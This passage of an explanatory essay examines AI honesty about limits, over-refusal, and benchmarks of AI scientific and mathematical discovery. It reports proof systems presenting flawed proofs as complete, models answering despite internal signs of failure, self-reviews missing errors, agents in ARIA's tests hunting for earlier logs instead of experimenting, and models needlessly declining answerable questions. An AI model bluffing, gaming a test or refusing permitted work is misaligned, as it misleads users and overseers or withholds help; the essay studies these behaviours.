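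A system's honesty about its limits therefore depends on more than its underlying model, and may also depend on its instructions. OpenAI's prompt for the third of these systems told the model not to return "until a complete proof is achieved", which didn't allow it to report that it had failed to find one.

The most dangerous mistakes were harder to spot. On Problem 5, which concerns equations with random noise, GPT-5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof, but the crucial step treated a result that holds almost everywhere (with possible exceptions on a negligible set of points) as if it held everywhere. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. They also noticed that the systems generally explained routine steps in great detail and rushed the hard ones, sometimes with a phrase like "standard arguments", so a reader who judged a proof by its easy parts would be badly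 misled.

The editors rejected 19 of the 39 submitted proofs. According to the editors' summaries, only four of the 19 included a clear admission that the proof was incomplete. A fifth began with such an admission but then mostly continued as if the problem had been solved.

For the third round, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks so that leaving a problem unanswered would score better than answering it wrongly. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra among other models, solved nine of the ten problems, and Astra on its own solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system. An entry called Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, and every proof it submitted had major errors.

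Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, was more careful. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that referees marked correctness from −1 to 1, and that Siege declined five problems, scoring zero on each. Three of the five proofs it submitted were correct, or 60%, compared with 70% for Astra, which attempted every problem. Siege's caution therefore didn't make its submitted proofs more reliable than Astra's, but it saved the referees from checking up to five more incorrect ones. The comparison can't show which approach is better because it covers so few problems and uses two different models.

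### The cost of caution

A model that declines every question never hallucinates, but it is useless. How much usefulness a model loses by being careful depends on whether it declines the right questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave accurate descriptions for 38.8% of the subjects they were asked about. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on almost 59%, because Llama declined far more often. Llama's caution prevented many errors, and it still described as many subjects accurately as Gemma did. In the same test, though, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all questions, which most people would find frustrating.

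*Know2Guess* (2026) separates questions that a model ought to answer from those it ought to decline.

| Model | Declined when it should | Declined when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 6% |

Qwen3.5-9B nearly matches Qwen3-8B's very high score in the first column, and it needlessly declines far fewer questions. These are all small models, so the figures are weak evidence about the best ones. But they do show that a model can recognise most unreasonable questions without refusing a third of the reasonable ones.

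Another drawback matters more for the hope of an AI Einstein. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" whenever its training data called a problem unsolved would seem admirably modest, but it would never solve an open problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a model that had tried about 4,000 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the prompt included an instruction to resolve a problem even if it was "open". That instruction encourages bluffing, but it also stops a model from assuming it can't solve a problem because nobody else has.

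A useful system would have to distinguish between three reasons for not answering. It may have failed to find an answer that exists, it may know that people have not found one, or it may have good reason to think that the available evidence can't settle the question. Amodei's example of particle theories that await better data is the third kind. Scoring all three as "abstained" hides the difference between a model that gives up easily and one that understands why a question is hard.

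A model's confidence about an open question is also difficult to check. If a model gives a new proof a 90% chance of being correct, researchers can't tell from a single verdict whether 90% was the right figure. They would need to collect many such claims, wait for the answers, and see whether about nine in ten held up. Checking proofs by machine shortens the wait, but outsiders can't check work they can't see. In October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical footing. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

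### Whether "I don't know" reflects anything inside the model

A sceptic could object that when a model expresses doubt, it is only producing more text. Its training data contain millions of sentences in which people hedge, and later training rewarded it for hedging where raters liked it. On this view, "I'm not sure" has no more to do with what the model knows than the invented birthdays did.

A model can appear to admit ignorance for reasons unrelated to what it knows. In the second round of First Proof, four rejected proofs included clear admissions that they were incomplete, and two of those came from a Princeton University system. Its builders reported that a technical fault had corrupted parts of the run, and that one sign of the fault was "Disclaimer" statements inserted by the program that coordinated the model's work. At least some of the system's apparent honesty may therefore have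 come from ordinary software. In *Know2Guess*, testers classified 67% of replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, as policy refusals. Such refusals follow a rule about what the model should discuss, so they aren't evidence of what it knows.

Developers can also ask a model to admit when it can't solve a problem. *Discover and Prove* (2026), which presents a system for proving theorems, includes a prompt instructing the model not to guess if it can't find a complete solution, and to present only the partial results it can prove. The prompt also supplies a sentence for admitting failure. Using that sentence is weak evidence that the model knows its limits unless it does so mostly when its proof would have been wrong. We judge people the same way, though they also learn the words "I don't know" from others.

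There is good evidence that models contain information about their own reliability. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options in a multiple-choice test with how often those options were correct. After the first stage of training, the calibration error was only 0.7 percentage points. Later training, which taught the model how a helpful assistant should express doubt, raised the error to 7.4 points. However, a multiple-choice test is a favourable case, because the model only has to spread its probability over a few listed options, and it has no such list when writing a proof.

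Kalai and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while processing a question, helps to predict whether its answer will be right. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar for models that reason in steps. When a problem had no solution, their internal activity reflected this, but they often answered anyway. In these cases the problem was the reverse of the one the sceptic raises, because the models had an internal signal that their answers did not reflect.

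Researchers can test whether a model is guessing, without examining its internals, by asking it the same question several times. If the answers differ in meaning, the model is probably guessing. This test would have flagged the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, even if the tester didn't know the correct date. But it catches only mistakes that vary between answers, so it would have missed GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated error about the exploding projectile.

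## Rediscovering known laws and finding invented ones

A language model trained on physics textbooks can recite Newton's law of gravity, so asking it to discover that law doesn't show whether it can make discoveries. Researchers have to keep the answer from the system. Some train a model only on old text, which shouldn't contain later discoveries. Others invent laws that no book has described.

### Formulas from tables of numbers

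Early discovery programs avoided this problem because they weren't trained on text. AI Feynman, which the physicists Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, searches for a formula that fits a table of numbers. There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so the program first looks for ways to simplify the problem. Newton's law of gravity, written out for two bodies in space, has nine inputs: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. The program trains a neural network to approximate the unknown formula, then uses the network to test whether moving both bodies by the same amount changes the force. It doesn't, so the program can replace the six coordinates with the three differences between them.

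Udrescu and Tegmark tested AI Feynman on 100 equations from Feynman's lectures. It found all of them, while the best earlier software found 71. But they had generated each table of data from the equation the program was meant to find, so AI Feynman, like BACON, worked on data that already fitted a formula. Kepler had to work out which quantities to compare before he could find a formula relating them, and AI Feynman automates only that last step.

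### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts well has also found the law behind its predictions. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits from many artificial solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it further on some examples of the gravitational force on a planet. Its predictions of the other forces were badly wrong, though a network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should have needed few examples to get them right. When the team used a formula-finding program to describe the predicted forces, the formulas made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems.

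Planets move in near-perfect ellipses, so a system can predict their paths by learning to continue an ellipse, without knowing about forces. Similarly, Kepler described the orbits correctly about 80 years before Newton published his law, but he thought a force from the Sun pushed the planets along their paths. The experiment shows that accurate predictions are poor evidence that a system has found a law. It doesn't show that a language model couldn't find a law, because this network had only processed coordinates and nothing in its training rewarded a short explanation.

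*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines the tests that automated discovery systems use to accept their own ideas. One common test requires a simplified description of a system to predict its own future. A description that replaces every state with zero does this perfectly, since the next state is always zero. It passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, although it contained no information about any of them. Requiring the description to preserve some measurable quantities as well ruled it out every time.

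### Models that have read only old books

To test whether a model could reach relativity, researchers need one trained only on what physicists of the time could have read. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a model on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) present TypewriterLM, whose training text ends just before the First World War. Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis (April 2026) uses a smaller model called GPT-1900.

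| Model | Text ends | Adjustable numbers | Training text (word fragments) | Earlier events recalled | Harder school science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 5.6% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 34.5% | 35.6% |

The last two columns come from tests by Luo and colleagues. The recall test described historical events from before each model's cutoff and asked for the year and some further information. The science test consists of multiple-choice questions for schoolchildren. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing, which would score about 25%, and TypewriterLM did about as well as GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. Some of the questions use modern language or ideas, which puts old-text models at a disadvantage. Even so, if one of these models failed to derive relativity,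 we would learn almost nothing about whether language models in general could.

The talkie team's closest thing to a discovery test used computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, then gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the example function encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The team thinks this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model could also make a one-character change by luck in that many attempts.

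They also suggest asking such a model for inventions that came after its cutoff, like the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computer Alan Turing described in 1936. Their April report contains no results from such a test.

### Machina Mirabilis

Hla's project comes closer to an Einstein test. He trained GPT-1900 further on physics texts, then used reinforcement learning to improve its answers about experiments that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists examples such as the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's own physics evaluation, and the card recommends a later version as the best. The score is hard to interpret because the scale is Hla's own, so the content of the model's replies matters more.

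Hla has published replies about light quanta and about the relation between gravity and acceleration. Replies on these subjects are easy to overrate. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Philipp Lenard reported in 1902 that brighter light frees more electrons but does not make them faster, which is hard to explain if light is a wave. Einstein proposed in 1905 that the energy of light comes in portions, or quanta. But Newton had already argued that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discuss his theory at length, so a model could write something similar to Einstein's proposal from memory.

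Einstein's proposal was new because it made the energy of each portion of light proportional to the light's frequency. This predicts how the energy of the electrons changes with the colour of the light, and later experiments confirmed it. A model that produced this relation would have achieved much more than one that only described light as coming in portions. Similarly, a model's output that gravity resembles acceleration may only restate Newton's corollary, unless it also applies the idea to light.

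The prompts also reveal part of the answer, because they single out the few experimental results that later overturned physics. Some of this guidance was available at the time. In a lecture that year, Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over physics, one of which was the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, but he didn't single out the photoelectric effect.

Reinforcement learning can also give the model hints. If a judge who knows modern physics marks the model's answers, each mark carries a little information about which answers turned out to be right, so the model could move towards twentieth-century physics without having read any. To avoid this, the judge would have to mark only qualities that a physicist in 1900 could have recognised, such as consistency with the reported results.

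Hla has also trained a related model, *GPT-1905*, on about 40 billion word fragments from before 1905. According to its model card, its training covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity. That makes it a better starting point than GPT-1900 for testing whether a model can get from Lorentz's theory to special relativity, though it is no larger.

### Leaks from the future

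A collection of old text can include newer text if its catalogue has wrong dates. According to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of Hla's base model was trained on some text from after 1900, so he trained this one from a cleaner base. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The current version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues blame such leaks on misdated documents and on modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

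Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, yet their 1913 model still produced some information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to catalogue dates. A catalogue may list a journal or series under the year of its first volume, so later volumes pass the filter. An Einstein test is especially vulnerable to this mistake because physicists publish in long-running journals. The *Philosophical Magazine*, for example, began in 1798 and published Niels Bohr's model of the atom in 1913.

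Recall tests probably understate leakage in the old-text models, because these models recall few events of any kind. By the stricter standard, none recalled more than 0.1% of events after its cutoff, which is about one event. The version of TypewriterLM with that result recalled only 6.2% of events before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, about 1.6% of the later events are in its training text (0.1 ÷ 6.2). By a looser standard, which doesn't require the correct year, the same calculation gives about 3%. The true share could be higher, since leaked events probably appear in fewer documents than legitimate ones, which would make them harder to recall.

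Researchers can also measure how much probability a model assigns to descriptions of later events. The talkie team did this with nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* and found that the descriptions became less probable, on average, for events after 1930. This confirms that the cutoff works on the whole, but it can't rule out a single leaked page about relativity, which might be enough to invalidate an Einstein test.

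Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also leak modern knowledge into it. The talkie team produced example questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's replies. After this stage, the smaller talkie wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, and allowed each answer in their examples to use only words from a particular pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of ordinary words such as "the" and "this".

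### What the archives leave out

Even a perfectly clean archive may be too small. Talkie's training text has 260 billion word fragments, less than 1% of the 30 trillion that LeCun gave for a typical modern model. Much of the text is also badly scanned. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription programs make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

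Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion fragments of text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, released in 2022. For now, the models that could be given a fair Einstein test are much weaker than the ones people want to test, whose training data already contains the answer.

The archives also poorly match what Einstein read. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library. Papers from the Royal Society, the main scientific source in the collection, make up 0.13%. Both TypewriterLM and talkie learned mainly from English text, while much of the physics that Einstein studied was in German.

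Libraries also tend to keep, and publishers to reprint, the books that later readers valued. Ideas that proved right may therefore make up a larger share of the surviving archive than of the literature in 1905, when a physicist had to pick them out from failed theories, now-forgotten pamphlets and private letters. A model trained on the archive would benefit from a century of other people's judgement, which could make rediscovery easier than the original discovery was. This bias doesn't remove every wrong idea, since many physics books about the ether survive.

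Asking a modern model to pretend that it lives in the past would avoid these problems, but it would not work as an Einstein test, because playing a physicist of 1900 does not remove what the model has learned about relativity. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent earlier periods. The modern Kimi K3 scored 94.4 on knowledge, compared with 22.6 for the conversational version of talkie, but talkie scored higher on how authentic its writing seemed, by 32.1 to 24.0. Kimi K3 would still make a more useful research assistant for a historian.

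### Disguising the history

Researchers can also test a modern model by disguising the discovery. In October 2026, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reported a small experiment with an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. In each trial, the model had to identify which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein did with Lorentz's. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Some trials used the explanations' real names. In the others, the researchers renamed every quantity, and some of these trials also included statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data.

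| Choice | Real names | Disguised, with statistics | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five episodes | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The disguise failed for relativity because 1/√(1 − *v*²) is recognisable even with its symbols renamed. Excluding relativity, the model was right in only 17 of 48 disguised trials with statistics (35%). The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging the explanations.

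The two invented episodes complicate this conclusion, because real names still helped the model a great deal even though it can't have read how those episodes turned out. Names can help by conveying meaning as well as by prompting recall. Someone who knows that a symbol stands for speed through the ether can ask whether anyone could measure it, which is much harder to think of from the letter *q* alone. A human physicist might also do badly on the disguised version, but the experiment had no human participants. It involved one fairly small model and five episodes, so it is better evidence that disguises need testing than that the best models only recall.

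### Albert's five worlds

Testing a system on invented laws avoids the problem that it may already know famous formulas. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, wanted to test the objection that language models can find only simple variations on rules they have already seen. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (June 2026) describes a system called Albert that investigates five simulated worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five rules, and experiments there give results quite unlike those on Earth.

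Albert consists of language-model agents with different jobs. An Explorer takes the first measurements with the world's three to six simulated instruments. A Theorist then proposes several hypotheses and experiments, a Director chooses the most useful one to test, and a Technician runs the experiment. These three repeat their steps until the Director decides that the theory is complete or 24 hours have passed. When the records get too long, a Chronicler condenses them.

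GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. Gemini found every rule in the causal world, where GPT-5.5 missed one. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and some were not found by any model. If every world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini at most 16. ARIA reports that scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

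These are the best results from three runs in each world, so they show Albert's best performance rather than its typical one. A scientist with three different theories of a real phenomenon could not pick the best by checking them against a known answer.

ARIA also doesn't penalise false rules. A theory with five true rules and 20 false ones gets full marks, although a scientist would have to test all 25 to use it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows how near misses can accumulate. It describes a test in which a model had to suggest what was missing from an account of some data, where the hidden term was 0.4 sin 3*x*. In each of three runs, an automatic filter accepted between two and five of the model's eight suggestions. The accepted terms included sin π*x* and sin 3.7*x*, but never sin 3*x*. A penalty for wrong answers, like the one Kalai and colleagues propose for exams,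 would discourage false rules.

In early runs, agents sometimes looked for logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments. ARIA now isolates each run, much as Young laid his corridor in sand so that the rats couldn't tell where they were from the sound of the floor. ARIA also keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't judge how strange they are. It raises the concern that worlds built with the help of language models may suit language models.

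Even with these doubts, the results count against the strongest version of the objection, since the models worked out rules that contradicted what they had read about Earth. The task was still easier than Einstein's in one respect, because ARIA supplied instruments suited to each world, and the choice of instruments suggests which quantities matter. ARIA gives no human scores for the five worlds, so it is hard to say whether finding three rules out of five is poor or impressive.

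### Three kinds of parallel physics

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, looked more closely at where models go wrong. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read everyday descriptions of an unfamiliar world and had to propose rules that explained them. They then restated the rules precisely, used them to predict what would happen in new situations, and checked their own work for mistakes. Each stage ran in a fresh session, so a model saw only its written answers from earlier stages. Zhang fixed the marking criteria in advance and ran each model five times in each world.

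| World | What is different | Trials passed | Errors missed in self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | A steady push gives a steady speed, and motion stops when the push ends | 6 of 15 | In 5 of 6 faulty trials |
| Aristotle's physics | Heavier things fall faster, and each substance has its natural place | 6 of 15 | In 7 of 9 faulty trials |
| Decay World | Measured quantities shrink by 1% per second | 0 of 15 | In 10 of 15 faulty trials |

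The pass rates understate how well the models did the physics. In the *F* = *mv* world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five trials, but failed three because its lists of rules were repetitive or badly organised. If Zhang had marked only the physics, nine of the 15 trials would have passed. The models also had to avoid words such as "inertia" and "energy", even to say that the idea didn't apply. In one Aristotelian trial, Claude said it would not assume that a feather falls just like an iron ball, and the reviewers counted this against it as a sign of modern knowledge.

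In four of its five trials in the *F* = *mv* world, Gemini wrongly gave the familiar law that force produces acceleration, although the descriptions explicitly said that a block reaches its full speed the instant someone pulls it. Its training seems to have outweighed the evidence it was given. Astronomers made a similar mistake when they proposed the planet Vulcan to preserve Newton's law of gravity.

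Decay World is the hardest to interpret. A weight on a spring starts with a swing of 10 cm, which shrinks by 1% per second to 3.7 cm after 100 seconds (0.99^100 is about 0.37). The models always predicted changes in the right direction, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions had the wrong size. They often assumed that the energy, rather than the swing, shrinks by 1% per second. That would leave a swing of about 6 cm, because a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing.

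Zhang treats these answers as leaks from ordinary physics, but the invented rule is itself flawed. Taken literally, it says that everything measurable shrinks at the same rate, which is geometrically impossible. If a pendulum's sideways swing shrinks to 90% of its original width, the height it reaches falls to about 81%, and both are measurable. A model that applied the 1% to one quantity and calculated another from it might therefore be reasoning correctly. The zero in the table is weak evidence of inability, both for this reason and because one wrong prediction was enough to fail a trial.

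The self-reviews are harder to excuse. Across the three worlds, 30 trials contained an error in the physics, and the model reported no error in 22 of them. These are small numbers, and both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro now have successors. But nobody knows the answer to an open question, so a researcher working on one would depend heavily on the model's ability to find its own mistakes.

Marking this kind of work is also difficult. Zhang used one Claude model and one GPT model as judges, and a person settled their disagreements. The person sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disagreements in the Aristotelian world, but with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 in the *F* = *mv* world. ARIA also uses language models as judges, though it reports that the scores matched regardless of which model did the marking and that people have checked many of them.

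### When nature is the obstacle

A system could pass all these tests and still discover nothing new. The laws in the tests are known to be discoverable, because people found the historical ones with the evidence of their time and the designers of invented worlds choose rules that a few instruments can reveal. Some of the laws that physics still lacks may be detectable only at energies that no accelerator can reach, and others may have no short statement. On this view, a machine as capable as Einstein could still find very little, because physicists have already found the laws within reach.

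Physicists have wrongly believed before that few fundamental laws remained to be found. In 1894 Albert Michelson, whose experiments had failed to detect the ether, said that the most important ones had probably all been discovered and that future progress would come from measuring to the sixth decimal place. Radioactivity, quantum theory and relativity followed within about ten years. Michelson was right that measurements would become more precise, but he couldn't know what they would reveal, and a lack of recent discoveries is no better guide today to what remains to be found.

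A new law can also come from repairing a conflict within a theory, rather than from new measurements. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* looks at eight new concepts in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, and finds that its own method of building concepts from measurements could account for only two. Physicists introduced at least four of the others to repair a conflict within the theory. For example, one known particle seemed to contain three identical quarks in the same state, which quantum mechanics forbids. Physicists resolved the conflict by proposing that quarks have another property, called colour, so that the three were not identical. Albert's worlds don't test this ability, because they reward a model for explaining measurements. A benchmark for it would give the model a theory that contradicts itself, instead of instruments, and check what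 the model added to repair it.

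## Open problems in mathematics

Researchers don't have to hide the answer to an open problem in mathematics, because nobody is supposed to know it yet. In October 2025, the best-known solutions credited to AI turned out to have come from papers other people had already published. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Computers have checked the proof, but nobody yet understands all of it, so mathematicians disagree about how much insight it shows.

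### Answers that were already in the library

Many of the early claims concerned questions left by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. Some are deep, but others stayed on lists for decades because they attracted so little attention that nobody had tried them, or nobody had noticed the answer.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that the site listed as open. Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers, and Weil deleted his post. The search was useful because such papers can be very hard to find, but GPT-5 had not discovered the solutions itself.

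In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved an easier version of an Erdős problem that was listed as open. A computer checked the proof and correctly found no mistakes. The problem takes a set of numbers such as 3, 4 and 7 and asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of different powers of them. The version Aristotle proved counts 1 as a power of each number, since 3^0, 4^0 and 7^0 all equal 1. Erdős also asked the question without those extra 1s, which makes it much harder, and Aristotle did not answer that version.

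### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample to a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2*n*. A grid with a carefully chosen spacing does slightly better, because many of its diagonals are one unit long. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this. He expected that, for large *n*, the number of pairs would stay below *n* raised to any fixed power above 1, such as *n*^1.01.

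Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and an innovative one, because the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Specialists had generally believed Erdős, so the result also counts against the worry that training always pulls a model towards a field's consensus. The model did not find the true maximum. Human mathematicians substantially improved its result within weeks, which they could hardly have done without understanding how the proof worked.

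The second conjecture, known as the Jacobian conjecture, dates from 1939 and concerns formulas that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, one pair of formulas turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*), which you can undo by subtracting *y*² from the first number. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch or shrink space around each point, and in this example it equals 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other formulas of the same kind can undo the change.

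On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he used Claude Fable 5 to find it. According to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), others had verified the result by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning. Checking was quick because a counterexample to this conjecture must send two different points to the same place, and anyone with the formulas and the two points can calculate the determinant and see where the points go.

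A counterexample that is easy to check can prove a conjecture false without showing why so many people failed to find an exception, or where to look for others.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over its origins

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians want to know whether an idealised fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, called a blowup. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean that the equations no longer fully described the flow. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for the solution to each.

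On 8 September 2026, OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents running an internal model had proved that a blowup can happen, and that it had a computer-checkable version of the proof. The proof relies on an outside force to set a fluid at rest in motion. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official wording of the problem allows such a force, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, but the proof doesn't settle whether a blowup can happen without one. Three days later, the institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

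Earlier on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had published their own AI-assisted findings about similar equations. They had stored drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Hindustan Times reports that Buckmaster asked whether the company had used them. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it became public, and that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, including through training. Outsiders cannot easily check either account.

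Even OpenAI's account leaves some of the credit with other people. The company said it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to a solution, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Knowing that a problem is within reach is a valuable hint, and Benrimoh and colleagues wanted to keep that kind of hint out of the Einstein test.

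On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a blowup with no outside force. They did not include a file of numerical data needed to check a crucial step, so nobody outside the team could fully verify the claim when it appeared.

### The October release

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results in OpenAI's October 2026 release of manuscripts, and says that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". If each result settled a different one of the roughly 4,000 problems the model tried, it succeeded on about 18%. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had already said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that he expected AI systems to work through the literature, trying thousands of conjectures and solving a few high-profile ones along the way.

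One high-profile result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million. The standard formula estimates about 78,628, which is 130 too many. Mathematicians want to know how large this error can become as the numbers grow.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error to the zeta function, which takes in a complex number and returns another. A complex number has two parts, like the coordinates of a point on a map, and its real part gives the east–west position. The inputs that make the zeta function zero are called its zeros. Apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, each zero adds a ripple to the count of primes. For primes up to *x*, the ripple grows like *x*^*r*, where *r* is the real part of the zero.

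Riemann's hypothesis is that *r* is exactly 1/2 for every non-trivial zero. If so, the error grows only slightly faster than the square root of *x*, and at *x* = 1,000,000 it could not exceed about 550. No smaller growth rate is possible, because the zeros are symmetric around the line *r* = 1/2. Any zero to the left of the line has a partner to the right, which would make a larger ripple. Computers have confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, but there are infinitely many, and a single exception would make the hypothesis false.

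OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the values of *r* stay below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.9, the error in counting primes up to a 100-digit number could have about 90 digits, compared with only about 50 under the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, said in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime.

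A 199-page paper, also written by AI, accompanied the proof. Mathematicians working through it found many familiar ideas. Keating said people had toyed with these ideas before but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. This is strong evidence for one of the optimists' main arguments, that recombining known ideas can solve very hard problems. It also means the quasi-Riemann proof may contain no new concept.

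### How Alpöge and Claude reached the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic had already asked Claude to prove the full hypothesis. In August 2026 an unreleased research version of Claude failed to do so but produced a new result on a related question, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product. Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier, and Anthropic did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

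Alpöge, who is 34, told an interviewer after graduating from Harvard in 2014 that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. He began concentrated work on it with Claude on 6 October, according to the timeline in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). They tried several approaches over the next few weeks before a breakthrough on 15 November, when they combined several existing methods. A day later they also had a proof of a more general hypothesis. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading.

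He started from a simpler setting in which mathematicians had already proved a similar statement. One example is counting the solutions to *y*² = *x*³ + 1 when only remainders after division by 7 matter. Of the 49 possible pairs of remainders, 11 are solutions. By the theorem, the number of solutions for a prime *p* must lie within 2√*p* of *p*, which here means between about 1.7 and 12.3. As in the Riemann hypothesis, a square root limits how far a count can differ from its expected value.

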